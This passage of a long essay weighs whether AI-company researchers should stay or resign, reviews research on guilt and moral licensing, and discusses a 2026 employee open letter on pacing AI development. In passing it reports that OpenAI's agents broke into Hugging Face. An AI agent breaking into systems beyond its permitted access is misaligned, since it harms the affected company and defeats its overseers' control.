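
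A threat to leave can change a manager's decision only if he believes it, would lose something if the employee left, and can keep her by making a change he is willing to make. An employee with savings and another offer is easier to believe than one who is waiting for her shares to vest. She also has to be hard to replace, which Curi says the best AI researchers are. And she has to name a change that would keep her, such as publishing test results before release. If she objects to the whole AI race, her manager can't offer one.

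The concessions a company makes to keep its staff depend largely on how much they would set it back. Losing one researcher harms a company less than delaying a model by six weeks in a race this close, but it may harm the company more than letting her publish some test results. So a single employee can expect to win minor concessions, and only a large group acting together could credibly threaten enough to win major ones. Perhaps no number of resignations would stop leaders who believe that a more reckless company will take over if they stop. Evaluators, staff transfers and short delays are roughly what one would expect such leaders to concede, although they might have chosen the same measures without any threat.

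Coxon announced that he had already left rather than threatening to leave, so Anthropic could not have kept him by changing anything. His exit may have given those who stayed more influence, because executives had seen that an employee might quit, give up his shares and reach a hundred million people. But if many like him leave, fewer people who agree with him will remain to say so in a group chat.

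Hirschman also noticed that some exits are incomplete. A customer who switches soap brands is done with the old one, but a parent who takes her children out of a bad state school still has to live among the people it educates. In such cases, he argued, members may stay too long because they fear things will get worse without them, and those who leave should keep fighting from outside. People who leave an AI company likewise still have to live with what it builds. This makes it reasonable for Coxon to speak publicly. It also means Sharma's critics have a better reason to object to his choice to become invisible, when he knew a great deal about the safeguards, than to the poem at the end of his letter.

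Amodei describes a way for people to put pressure on a company without working there. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has an interest in believing this, since this "race to the top" is his justification for running a frontier company. Zarkesh thinks the race has not worked, because Anthropic has alienated the companies it hoped to influence. But if Amodei is right, the method should work on Anthropic too. A researcher could turn down its offer and say that she would have accepted before it dropped its promise to pause.

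### Staying and leaving compared

Suppose a safety researcher is deciding whether to stay or resign and say why. Let one unit be the value of a one-percentage-point increase in the chance that her company holds back a dangerous model until it is safe. The numbers are invented.

| | Stay | Resign and say why |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research her replacement would not do | 0.6 | 0 |
| Persuading executives | 0.3 | 0 |
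| Speeding the company up | −0.1 | 0 |
| Safety research in her next job | 0 | 0.3 |
| Public attention | 0 | 1% × 10 = 0.1 |
| Total | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The last input assumes that her resignation has a 1 per cent chance of drawing about as much attention as Coxon's, and that such attention would add 10 percentage points to the chance of the model being held back.

Staying comes out ahead, and it still does if any one of the other inputs is quite badly wrong. Staying is worth 0.5 if executives never listen to her, or if her replacement would do half of the research she thought only she would do. If she speeds the company up three times as much as she supposed, staying is worth 0.6. If her next job is twice as useful, leaving rises only to 0.7.

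Whether leaving does more good than staying depends on how likely it is to attract public attention. If attention would raise the chance of holding the model back by 10 percentage points, leaving is better once the chance of getting attention exceeds 5 per cent. At 10 per cent, leaving raises the chance of holding the model back by 1.3 points, compared with 0.8 for staying. If attention would raise that chance by only 1 point, she would need a more than 50 per cent chance of getting attention for leaving to be better.

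She has no good way to estimate either number. Nobody knows how much Coxon's resignation changed what the companies did, so the 10 points are a guess. If she treats his case as typical, she will put her chance of being noticed near 100 per cent and conclude that leaving is worth more than 10. But others had said the same things before Coxon, as Lichtenberg (2026) observes in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. She has heard of him because his posts spread, and she has probably never heard of most people who quit for the same reasons. She should start from how often such resignations get attention, then adjust for her own position and for how frightened the public is at the time.

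The result is different for someone with Coxon's job, because a pretraining researcher makes models more capable. Suppose he does no safety research and speeds the company up by 0.5 more than his replacement would. Even if he persuades executives as well as she does, staying is worth 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. If he leaves the industry and nobody reads his post, leaving is worth 0, which is still better. On these numbers, a critic could not say that Coxon made other people worse off by keeping his hands clean, whether or not his resignation changed anything at Anthropic.

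A defender of staying could answer that Coxon might have changed jobs inside the company. Some of the staff Anthropic moved to safety work that autumn came from pretraining. If Coxon had stayed a few months longer and asked to join them, his options would have been much more like her two columns.

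## Whether guilt leads people to act or turns them inward

A researcher who stays at an AI company because she thinks she does more good there may still feel guilty about what it is building, and critics may accuse her of feeling guilty instead of acting. Hannah Arendt, Iris Marion Young and Nate Soares have each made similar complaints about very different people. Psychologists have mostly viewed guilt more favorably, and since the 1960s they have run experiments on how it affects what people do.

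### Arendt and Young on guilt and responsibility

In *Eichmann in Jerusalem*, Arendt describes young Germans who had outbursts of guilt over crimes their parents' generation had committed. She thought they had nothing to feel guilty about, and that feeling guilty when one has done no wrong is gratifying because it seems noble. Gatta's *There Is a Corpse in the Room* quotes her phrase for this, "cheap sentimentality", and notes that Arendt said much the same of white liberals in the United States.

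Arendt thought these young Germans should have been angry, because men who really were guilty, and felt no guilt, still held public office all around them. But anger at such men, unlike sorrow about the dead, could damage a career. Suppose a young civil servant in Bonn weeps over Anne Frank's diary but never asks what the head of his department did during the war. His guilt is mistaken, because he harmed nobody. It is also convenient, because it lets him feel serious about the past while he avoids the one thing he could do about it. Arendt later wrote that where everyone is guilty, nobody is, and that confessions of collective guilt protect the actual culprits.

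Gatta asks where this leaves the victims' descendants, who still suffer. Arendt answered that people can be responsible for putting something right without being guilty of it, much as an heir has to pay the debts on a house although someone else ran them up.

Young, an American political philosopher, used a similar distinction for what she called structural injustice, which comes about when many people act within accepted rules. One of her examples is a single mother who can't find a flat she can afford near her work, though no landlord, employer or official has done her any particular wrong. According to *Complicity in Structural Injustice*, Young argued in her last book that assigning guilt in such cases is "both inappropriate and unhelpful". It is inappropriate because nobody did the wrong that guilt implies, and unhelpful because it makes people dwell on their own past conduct when they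 should be considering what they can change together. A landlord, for example, might spend a public meeting defending his rents as fair instead of discussing how to get more flats built.

Some philosophers think Young separated the two ideas too sharply. *Complicity in Structural Injustice* describes a rival view, that people who take part in an unjust structure are complicit in it and therefore owe the victims compensation and better conduct in future. *Two forms of responsibility* (2023) argues that Arendt's writings don't support Young's separation, and that responsibility for unjust structures can look backward as well as forward. This seems right, since we usually decide who should fix something partly by asking who helped to cause it. But these objections don't answer Young's claim that guilt is unhelpful, which depends on how people behave when they feel guilty.

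### Soares on people who feel they never do enough

Nate Soares, who has long worked on the dangers of advanced AI, writes about people who feel guilty for doing too little in *Replacing guilt*, a series of blog posts. Some of them binge-watch television and use their guilt to drive themselves the next day. Others feel guilty whenever they stop working before they literally fall over. Soares thinks guilt is an unhealthy and inefficient motive, and says that relying on it is common, "especially among effective altruists". In *Half-assing it with everything you've got*, he adds that guilt and shame drain motivation in many of his friends and lead to akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgement.

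Soares also argues, in *Don't steer with guilt*, that guilt is a tool "that works by not occurring". If a woman knows she would feel terrible about missing her sister's wedding, she books the train early, attends, and never feels guilty. But if she feels guilty every Sunday night about how she spent the weekend, the threat of guilt fails about fifty times a year, and there is little reason to expect it to work next week. Soares would tell her to treat each failure as information about what to do next.

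Soares writes for people who are trying hard to help others, and he thinks guilt makes them worse at it. Unlike Arendt, he doesn't accuse anyone of enjoying guilt. But he reports that, within a few months, three people told him he had broken their motivation. One cared less about the work, another could no longer force himself to do it, and a third could no longer use guilt as motivation. Soares regarded this as partly intended and went on to suggest other sources of motivation. Still, since these people missed guilt, it must have been motivating some of their work.

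Psychologists have found some support for the idea that guilt works best when people anticipate it. *'Imagined guilt' vs 'recollected guilt'* reports that people who anticipate guilt give more to charity and are less likely to cheat in exams, whereas guilt that people already feel leads some to make amends and others to punish themselves. The evidence that guilt drains self-control is less consistent. FORRT's *How Guilt and Pride Shape Subsequent Self-Control* describes a 2012 study in which people who felt guilty about giving in to temptation were then worse at resisting it. When Furukawa (2025) repeated the study in Japan, he found no such harm and some indirect benefits, for example through the importance people placed on their goals. FORRT, which keeps records of replications, classes the result as mixed.

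### Guilt as a reason to make amends

Roy Baumeister, Arlene Stillwell and Todd Heatherton argued in an influential 1994 review that guilt arises mainly between people and protects their relationships, because it leads those who have hurt someone to make up for it. The psychologist June Tangney distinguished guilt, the thought that one did something bad, from shame, the thought that one is bad. A man who forgets his friend's birthday will probably ring her if he thinks "that was thoughtless", but he may avoid her if he thinks "I'm a useless friend".

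On Tangney's account, shame causes much of the self-absorption that critics blame on guilt. The man who rings his friend is thinking about her disappointment, so he isn't showing what Williams called reflexive concern. But people often feel guilt and shame at once, and Soares mostly discusses them together.

Guilt seems to lead people to act from early in life. *The expression of self-conscious emotions and their motivational and communicative function* describes an experiment in which toddlers accidentally broke an adult's favourite toy. Those who reacted as if guilty, by confessing or trying to mend it, later helped the same adult more often and more quickly with something else.

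In *Guilt drives prosociality across 20 countries*, Molho, Soraperra and colleagues compared guilt and shame in 7,978 adults using dictator games, in which one person alone decides how to divide money with another. They varied guilt by changing what people knew about the consequences of their choices, and shame by changing whether others could see those choices. People gave more when they knew how they might hurt someone, but being observed made little difference.

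Information can change behaviour for reasons other than guilt. But PsyPost's *New study across 20 countries suggests guilt not shame motivates generosity* quotes the researchers as saying that people more sensitive to guilt responded more strongly to the information, as one would expect if guilt was at work. However, the University of Amsterdam's *Guilt makes us more prosocial* (2025) reports that people often avoided guilt by deliberately ignoring the effects of their decisions, and that those who could do this gave less.

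### Whom guilty people repay

People who feel guilty may give more to the person they hurt by giving less to someone else. Ilona de Hooge and colleagues tested this in 2011 with games for three people. They made some participants feel guilty towards one of the others, then asked them to divide something such as lottery tickets. The guilty participants gave their victim more than the control group did, but they took the extra from the uninvolved third person's share rather than their own.

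Suppose you have 30 tickets to split with Anna and Ben, and would normally give each person 10. If you feel guilty towards Anna, you could give her 15 and keep only 5 for yourself. The people in de Hooge's experiments behaved more like someone who gives Anna 15, keeps 10 and leaves Ben with 5. If you did that, Ben would have good reason to think your guilt was about your relationship with Anna, not fairness.

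This finding is now doubtful. Later studies in Romania and Japan found that guilty people paid out of their own share. *Does Guilt Motivate Prosocial Behavior at the Expense of Others?* then reported two more preregistered experiments, the first with 254 people in Japan and the second with 263 in Japan and 300 in the Netherlands. In both countries, guilty people compensated the victim at their own expense. De Hooge's original results came from the Netherlands, so cultural differences can't easily explain the disagreement. Unless other researchers replicate the effect, critics of guilt shouldn't rely on it.

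Guilty people in all these experiments did favour the victim, however, and a wider review found the same. *The Relationship Between Guilt and Prosocial Behavior* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2018) combined the results of 46 papers. In 14 of these, researchers had made some people feel guilty and compared them with a control group. The guilty people were more helpful by 0.24 of a standard deviation, which psychologists call a small effect. The difference was 0.47 when they could help the victim, but only 0.12 when the help went to someone else. If helpfulness follows a bell curve, the average guilty person helped the victim more than about 68 per cent of the control group did, and helped other people more than about 55 per cent did. Both figures would be 50 per cent if guilt had no effect.

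The difference between 0.47 and 0.12 is probably real, but these figures may overstate it. Fifteen of the 38 comparisons come from papers by de Hooge and her colleagues. When people have to divide a fixed number of tickets, anything they add to the victim's share must come out of another share. A person who took tickets from Ben to repay Anna might have helped Ben if Anna had not been there. In an older experiment, people who thought their carelessness had ruined a study afterwards gave more to an unrelated charity.

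Guilt may also wear off quickly. Tang and colleagues note that in a two-round game, de Hooge's participants favoured their victim in the first round but not the second. Short-lived guilt is enough if one payment makes up for the harm, but not if the victim needs help for years.

### Punishing oneself when nobody can be repaid

Guilt can lead people to punish themselves when they cannot make amends to the person they hurt. In a 2009 experiment by Rob Nelissen and Marcel Zeelenberg, people believed that their low scores had cost a partner money, and in the next round they could impose penalties on themselves. They did so more when they had no chance to make up for the loss. In a separate study based on an imagined situation, guilty people denied themselves a pleasure. Pacific Standard's *I Am Forever in Your Debt* quotes the two psychologists as saying that nobody punished themselves in this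 way if they could compensate the victim. The psychologists named this self-punishment the Dobby effect, after the house-elf in Harry Potter who hurts himself when he has disobeyed.

In *Moral Masochism*, Inbar, Pizarro and colleagues asked 46 students to write about the time they had felt most guilty, the time they had felt saddest, or their last trip to buy groceries. Each student then received six electric shocks. The first was 30 volts, which people can feel but don't find painful. Before each of the other five, the student could raise or lower the voltage by 10 or leave it unchanged. Students who wrote about guilt averaged 53.5 volts over those five shocks, compared with 43.7 for those who wrote about sadness and 43.1 for those who wrote about groceries. In the guilt group, students who took stronger shocks also reported a bigger fall in their guilt (a correlation of 0.57).

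So people may be able to relieve guilt by suffering, without helping anyone, as critics of guilt suspect. But the study was small. After the researchers excluded participants who had guessed its purpose, only 13 students remained in the guilty group, although 27 more participants gave similar results. The guilty group's average was also slightly below 56 volts, the level at which six of the first author's colleagues began to find the shocks unpleasant. In 1994, Baumeister and his co-authors had found little evidence that guilty people want to suffer, and the later evidence is suggestive at best.

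People may also accept some of this suffering so that the victim will see it. In a later experiment by Nelissen, people who thought they had let someone down accepted stronger shocks only when that person was in the room. He took this as a way of showing remorse. The victim might find it reassuring, but would probably rather be repaid.

If the Dobby effect is real, it complicates Williams's view that a large sacrifice counts against self-indulgence. Suppose George works on chemical weapons for ten years, then gives up his salary and lives in a bare room. He is clearly not looking for an easy way to admire himself. But he may want the hardship because it eases his guilt, and his hardship doesn't help anyone the weapons could hurt. We would need to know whether he gave up the money in order to do something else, such as speak freely to an arms inspector about what he knew.

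He might also do some unrelated good, such as giving a tenth of his salary to a hospital, and keep making weapons. *Influences of past moral behavior* (Ferguson, 2024) combined 132 results from 14,443 people who had first done or recalled something bad. They reliably made up for it in studies that measured whether they then did something good, but they did not reliably hold back in studies that measured whether they did something else bad. These studies are about past behaviour and not guilt as such, but their results fit his case.

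### Guilt about harm that many people share

Young's landlord and Arendt's young Germans have no particular person to repay. Iyer, Leach and Crosby's 2003 paper, *White guilt and racial compensation*, reports two studies of guilt in such a situation. White Americans felt guiltier when they believed they had unearned advantages or saw white people as the perpetrators of discrimination. Those who felt guiltier were more likely to support affirmative action that would compensate African Americans. But guilt did not predict support for policies that promote equality in other ways, such as widening opportunities. Sympathy for African Americans predicted support for a broader range of policies.

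This is fairly good evidence for Young, who wanted people to change structures and not only settle debts. It also favours Soares, who wants people to act because they care about something outside themselves. But a correlation between feeling guilty and supporting a policy doesn't show that guilt caused the support, and people can tell a researcher which policy they prefer without giving anything up.

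People who feel this sort of guilt sometimes act on it, even when that means spending money. The Smith School of Business describes research in which shoppers high in white guilt preferred black-owned businesses even if these were more expensive or had lower ratings. The shoppers had not personally wronged the owners, so people can act on guilt without making amends to a specific victim. They may need only someone who seems appropriate to make amends to. But PsyPost's *Outrage at individual bigotry may undermine support for systemic racial justice* describes a study in which expressing outrage at one bigot relieved white people's guilt about their advantages and made them less inclined to do anything further.

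Environmental damage is a harder case, because the harm is spread over billions of people. Tang and colleagues also looked at guilt as a personality trait. People more prone to guilt were more helpful overall (a correlation of 0.36) and especially ready to compensate someone (0.53), but no readier to behave well towards the environment (−0.02). That near-zero correlation is notable because personality studies mostly rely on what people say about themselves, which tends to inflate correlations. In a French experiment, people who recalled something they felt guilty about were no more willing to behave well towards the environment either.

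The evidence therefore moderately supports the idea that guilt helps most when a person can repay someone, and least when the harm is diffuse or beyond repair. But in the personality studies, guilt-prone people were about as helpful to others as to victims. Few of these experiments lasted long enough to show what happens to someone who feels guilty for years about something she can't put right.

### Guilt in effective altruism and AI safety

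Many effective altruists think they should prevent suffering wherever they can, which is close to the doctrine of negative responsibility. Someone who believes this can feel guilty about every child whom a larger donation would have saved. He didn't injure those children, will never know who they are, and could always have given more. If the experiments are a reliable guide, guilt will be a poor motive for him and may lead him to punish himself. Working until he collapses looks a little like turning up the voltage of the shocks, although his work, unlike the shocks, presumably helps some people.

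The first-hand evidence for this is thin. Soares describes his friends and readers, and people who struggle with guilt are more likely than others to read a series about replacing it. His impressions don't establish how common such guilt is or whether it wears people out. Someone who works seventy hours a week because he thinks the world is in danger may be exhausted from the hours or the fear rather than from guilt. To separate these causes, researchers would have to follow people for several years and measure their guilt before they burned out.

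Soares's advice is also about guilt for doing too little. But an engineer who trains more capable models at a frontier company may feel guilty because he thinks he is helping to cause a disaster. If he is right, his guilt is accurate, and he shouldn't drop it unless something else will restrain him. He can still treat it as information, as Soares advises. If he feels guilty about the same task every week, he should find out whether the task is wrong, so that he can either stop doing it or stop reproaching himself.

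His possible victims are everyone alive, and the disaster hasn't happened, so he has nobody to make amends to. The research suggests ways his guilt could go wrong, though applying it to him is guesswork. He might donate much of his salary but keep training larger models. He might support payments to people who lose their jobs to AI but not rules that would slow his employer. Or he might avoid reading the safety tests, as people in the dictator games avoided finding out whom they would hurt.

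Guilt should be more useful when an AI company has already harmed someone in particular. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the staff responsible knew whom they had harmed, and could apologise and help repair the damage. But they might feel relieved too soon, since Hugging Face could be fully satisfied while the next model was just as dangerous.

Anticipated guilt is probably more useful for preventing harm than guilt about the past. Before a release, an engineer could ask herself what she would say to the people harmed if she had agreed to skip a test. This makes her think about those people while she can still insist on the test.

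Soares hopes that people can do without even this. He asks readers to drop their sense of obligation and see what they would work on without it. Someone who still wants to make AI safe no longer needs guilt to motivate him. An engineer who tries this and finds he has stopped caring about the safety tests should keep his guilt until he finds another reason to care.

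## Whether symbolic gestures take the place of costly action

An engineer who feels guilty about the model he is training could sign an open letter calling for slower progress, feel better, and go back to training it. His signature may have value because of what it stands for, but a critic will suspect that it has replaced something harder, such as refusing the work. Psychologists have tested suspicions like this in research on moral licensing, the hypothesis that doing something good makes people freer to act badly or do less afterwards.

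They have proposed two explanations. One is that people build up moral credit by doing good, like deposits in a bank account, and later draw on it. A woman who buys carbon offsets before a long flight feels that she has made up for the damage, even though she doesn't think the plane will burn less fuel. The other is that a good record works as a credential, which changes how people interpret what they do next. In *Licensing via Credentials*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) mention an observation that restaurants were more likely to turn away a Black couple for breaking the dress code if they had already turned away a white couple for the same reason. Presumably the first refusal let the staff see the second as fair.

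If signing earns the engineer credit, he still thinks the training is wrong but feels he has done his share. If it gives him a credential, he may stop thinking the training is wrong, because he takes his public call for caution as evidence that he isn't reckless. The credential would do more harm in the long run, since he would no longer see anything to make up for.

Signing could also lead him to do more. People learn what they are like partly from what they do, so the engineer may conclude that he is someone who acts on this issue and agree to something harder next time. Psychologists call this a consistency effect. Fundraisers rely on it when they make a small request before a large one, which is known as the foot-in-the-door technique. Ferguson and colleagues cite a 1979 experiment in which people who had agreed to help promote a blood drive were more likely to sign up to give blood than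 people who had not been asked to help.

### The first experiments

Benoît Monin and Dale Miller started this line of research in 2001. In their first study, as Xiao and colleagues describe it, people judged whether five statements about women were right or wrong. One group read blatantly sexist statements, such as "Most women are better off at home taking care of the children", while the other read milder ones that began with "Some women". Everyone then read about a cement company that needed an aggressive, confident negotiator, and said whether the job suited a man or a woman better.

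People who had read the blatant statements had more chances to reject sexism. Men who had read them then preferred a man for the job more strongly than men who had read the milder statements, by 0.87 of a standard deviation, which is a large effect. Among women, the difference was only 0.10.

In the second study, people first chose the best of five job applicants. The outstanding candidate was a white woman, a Black man or a white man, depending on the group. People who had seen the outstanding woman or Black man were later more willing to say that a different job suited men or white people. Choosing the outstanding candidate was a fairly minor good deed, because people only had to pick the applicant with the best grades from the best college.

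In 2009, Sonya Sachdeva, Rumen Iliev and Douglas Medin extended the idea to charitable giving. They asked people to write a story about themselves using positive words such as "fair" and "generous", negative words such as "greedy" and "selfish", or neutral words such as "book" and "keys". Those who used positive words then offered less to charity than the neutral group, and those who used negative words offered more. The researchers concluded that people keep their moral self-image in balance, and do less good when it is already high.

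### Repeating the experiments

Irene Blanken and colleagues repeated the writing experiment three times, with 105, 150 and 940 people, and none of the three confirmed the original result (*Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect*, 2014). The exercise left giving about the same, whereas it had reduced giving in the original experiment. According to Ferguson and colleagues, another team used the same kind of exercise in 2009 and found that people behaved more generously after describing their moral traits.

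The study with the sexist statements replicated better. Many laboratories jointly repeated it with more than 3,000 people and found licensing, but the effect was only about 0.15. Xiao and colleagues repeated the study with the five applicants, using 932 people online. In the scenario about race, the effect was close to zero (0.02 to 0.08, depending on whom they included). In the scenario about gender, people who had seen the outstanding woman were *less* inclined to prefer a man, by 0.38 to 0.50.

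Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg (2015), in *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing*, combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and estimated an effect of 0.31. The studies averaged 81 people each, which is far too few, since an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size requires about 330 people divided into two groups. Small studies usually miss a modest effect, and those that find one tend to overestimate it. If researchers publish mainly the studies that find an effect, the published average will be too high, and Blanken and colleagues found larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones.

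Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, tried to correct for this. They started from a later collection of studies, in which they found some mistakes. In one case an effect of about 0.5 appeared as 3.2, because the original researchers had mislabelled a column of figures. After removing duplicates and fixing errors, Kuper and Bott had 76 results with an average effect of 0.27. They then made two corrections:

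- They plotted each result against its margin of error. If nobody has hidden any failures, small studies should find the same effect on average as large ones. If small studies find bigger effects, one can extend the line back to an imaginary study with no error at all and read off its result. This gave −0.05, or no licensing.
- They estimated how much less likely an unsuccessful study was to appear in the collection, and adjusted the average to allow for the missing ones. This gave 0.18.

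Kuper and Bott think that the first figure may be too low and the second too high.

Kristin Donnelly and 22 doctoral students avoided the problem of missing studies by running new ones. They drew studies at random from the literature and repeated each online with about two and a half times as many people, according to their slides, *Moral Licensing* (Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues, 2024). About three quarters of the 25 findings they tested had originally shown licensing. Only two did in the repeats, one of them barely. Five showed consistency, and the other 18 showed no clear effect.

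### Whether anyone is watching

Donnelly and colleagues ran all their tests online, where people answer alone at a screen. Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, think this may be why so many recent attempts to find licensing have failed. They suggest that licensing depends on reputation, because someone who has just impressed others can be a little less generous and still look good. She doesn't have that freedom if nobody saw what she did.

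A meta-analysis combined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. The effect was 0.65 when an experimenter or someone else directly observed the participants, and 0.13 when nobody did. After correction for publication bias, these fell to 0.51 and −0.01.

This explanation is attractive, but the figure for observed people comes from only 11 results and 546 participants, and the plausible range after correction runs from 0 to 0.79. The experiments also differed in many other ways, so something other than observation may explain the difference. If reputation explains licensing, licensing should be weaker when the audience changes, because the new audience doesn't know about the earlier good deed. Ferguson and colleagues compared experiments in which the same people seemed to see both acts with experiments in which different people seemed to see each act, and found no reliable difference in licensing.

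### What size of effect to believe

Critics of symbolic gestures mostly worry that people will do less good, not that they will start cheating or discriminating. Ferguson and colleagues analysed 217 results from 31,242 people who had first done something good, or had imagined or remembered doing so. They found a licensing effect of 0.25 in studies that measured later bad behaviour, although one correction for unpublished studies reduced this to about zero. In 109 results that measured later good behaviour, the average effect was 0.03. The exception was the foot-in-the-door experiments, in which people who had agreed to a small request did more good when they received a larger one, an effect of about 0.44.

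The results of Ferguson and colleagues supported neither of the two explanations of licensing. If people are using up credit, they should hold back where a bad act would make them look like hypocrites, but licensing appeared there too. If people are relying on credentials, licensing should be most reliable when the second act is open to interpretation and concerns the same issue as the first, but those cases showed slight consistency instead. Both findings largely disappeared when the researchers classified ambiguous acts differently, so they are not strong evidence against either explanation.

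For most situations, a credible estimate of the licensing effect is between 0 and 0.15. The effect may be considerably larger when other people are watching, but that needs better evidence.

To see what these figures would mean, suppose that organisers randomly choose 1,000 of 2,000 supporters of a cause and get them to sign an online petition. They then ask everyone to give up a Saturday to campaign. Of the 1,000 people who didn't sign, 500 agree. If willingness follows a bell curve, the number of signers who agree is:

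| Effect of signing on willingness | Size | Signers who agree |
|---|---|---|
| Average for later good acts | −0.03 | 488 |
| Large re-test of the sexist-statements study | −0.15 | 440 |
| Uncorrected 2015 average | −0.31 | 378 |
| People under observation, corrected | −0.51 | 305 |
| Small request followed by a larger one | +0.44 | 670 |

On the first row, the organisers lose 12 volunteers by running the petition, and on the last they gain 170. The last row describes their situation best, because they are following a small request with a larger one for the same cause. The figure of 170 comes mostly from older studies with fewer than a hundred people each, so they shouldn't count on gaining that many, though Ferguson and colleagues found no sign that missing studies had inflated it. The organisers would get this benefit only if they made the second request.

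### Tokens in public and in private

In 2014, Kirk Kristofferson, Katherine White and John Peloza directly studied token support, meaning gestures that take almost no effort, such as signing a petition. Critics call people who offer nothing else slacktivists. Ferguson and colleagues summarise the results as showing that people who had shown support in private went on to help more, and that licensing appeared only when both the earlier support and the later request were public.

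This fits Rotella and colleagues' suggestion that licensing depends on reputation. Someone who wears a charity's badge has already shown others that he cares, so he may feel less need to donate. If he keeps the badge in his pocket, he gets no credit for it and may instead take it as a reminder of what he values.

In their review *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior* (2015), Elizabeth Mullen and Benoît Monin argue that people tend to stay consistent with a past moral act when they think about how it connects with their values, and to license themselves to do less good afterwards when they think concretely about what they did. If so, signers might do less after a campaign thanks them for "making a difference" than after one asks why they signed. But Ferguson and colleagues found no reliable difference between experiments that drew attention to people's identity and those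 that drew attention to their behaviour.

Donnelly and colleagues also cite a 2020 experiment by Linda Thunström in which people who had offered "thoughts and prayers", a gesture people often mock, gave less to charity. They seem to have repeated the experiment, since their list of procedures includes asking Christians to pray before deciding on a donation. But they don't name it among the re-tests that showed licensing or those that showed consistency.

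A gesture can only replace something a person would otherwise have done. Most people who share a post about a famine would not have given money if they had never seen it. If someone shares the post and gives nothing, a critic who accuses her of slacktivism still doesn't know whether sharing stopped her from giving.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of several frontier AI developers published *Pacing the Frontier*. They said that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than anyone can understand or control. They wrote that society might need to buy time, but that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down by itself. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI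 development.

So they were asking for the ability to slow down, without asking anyone to do so yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz, who strongly supports the letter, points out that this wording let people sign even if they thought it was too early to act. Some of the signers hardly agreed with each other. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

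The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list on launch day with 1,134 signers, and Willison reports 1,324 in early August. The signers included Dario Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic, as well as the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

Signing took a few minutes, and nobody had to stop work, give up pay or promise anything. At Anthropic, where the chief executive had signed, an employee risked very little. Signing may have been more awkward at Meta. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* notes that on the day Meta's chief scientist signed, Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival companies' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". On launch day, 267 of the signers, nearly a quarter, were anonymous. Some may have feared consequences at work and others may just have wanted privacy, but they were not signing to impress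 the public.

The companies' first responses were friendly. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to government-led work and that Anthropic was glad to see broad agreement. Meta declined to comment. Sam Altman said in a podcast interview the same day that AI companies might have to pace development to give society time to adapt. The letter can't be given much credit for his remark, for the training pauses that summer or for Amodei's essay in September, which has almost the same title, because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in a week before the letter appeared. That disclosure gave executives a strong reason of their own to talk about slowing down.

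### Two readings of the letter

A critic could say that the letter let its signers object to the race while still taking part in it, since they asked a government to act later and kept working in the meantime. An engineer whose colleagues had seen his name on the list might feel less pressure to refuse a project, and his managers could point to the letter as proof that they took the danger seriously. If Rotella and colleagues are right about observation, one would expect licensing when everyone at the office can read the list. But an engineer can't gain much of a reputation by signing a letter that his chief executive and a thousand other people have also signed.

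A defender can answer that the signers were asking for something none of them could bring about alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in his comment on the letter that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally. The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI* quotes a similar comment from Shantanu Jain, also of OpenAI. He said it was in the interest of each company and country "to push the accelerator all the way down", even if humanity would be better off otherwise. If they are right, an engineer who refuses a project may slow his own company slightly but have almost no effect on the overall pace of AI development.

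John Schulman, a founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said the letter helped to establish common knowledge. Suppose researchers at three companies would each support a joint slowdown, but each group thinks the other two want to race, so none of them proposes it. Once all three have signed the same public list, each knows what the others think, and knows that the others know it too. A signature can do this even if it requires no sacrifice. But because signing this letter required so little sacrifice and its requests were so modest, the others can infer only that a colleague wants the option of slowing down, not that he would ever use it, and Sawyer's comment suggests that he might not.

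The defence is also better for some signers than for others. Unlike a junior engineer, Amodei can negotiate with rival companies, and he could have started designing limits without waiting for the government, as Schulman urged the companies to do. When a chief executive signs a request for coordination, it is fair to ask what he has already offered his competitors.

The signers kept working, but both readings predict that, since someone who thinks stopping alone is pointless will carry on until there is an agreement. To choose between the readings, one would have to know whether signing made people less willing to take costly action. Comparing signers with other employees won't settle that, because the people who signed were probably more worried to begin with.

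Inviting employees at random would help test whether signing a letter makes people less likely to refuse unsafe projects. Suppose the organisers of a future letter personally invite 1,000 randomly chosen employees to sign, and leave another 1,000 to hear about it on their own. In the first group 400 sign, and in the second 100. Over the next six months, 44 people in the first group and 50 in the second refuse a project on safety grounds. That would be 6 fewer refusals among 300 extra signers, or 2 for every 100. But with numbers this small, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 10. The organisers would need about 20,000 employees in each group to detect such an effect reliably.

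It would be more practical for the organisers to ask each signer to promise publicly to stop working on automated AI research if the other leading companies accept the same limit and inspectors can verify it. The promise would require nothing of a signer unless the others agreed, so he could not object that acting alone is useless. He might reasonably object to the terms or doubt that the inspections would work, and the organisers would then have to ask what terms he would accept. If most signers agreed to some version of the promise, it would be hard to maintain that the letter had taken the place of more demanding action. If most refused every version, competition was probably not the main reason they had not stopped.

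## Whether self-indulgence can be told from conscience

George's motive for refusing the laboratory job doesn't determine whether he was right to refuse it. The same goes for an engineer who won't work on a dangerous AI model, so a critic who proves that the engineer is self-indulgent still hasn't shown that he should have taken part.

Refusals that are valuable mainly for what they express are a partial exception. If Anscombe had opposed Truman's degree only to get her name in the papers, her protest would have lost some of its value, much as an apology does when the speaker isn't sorry.

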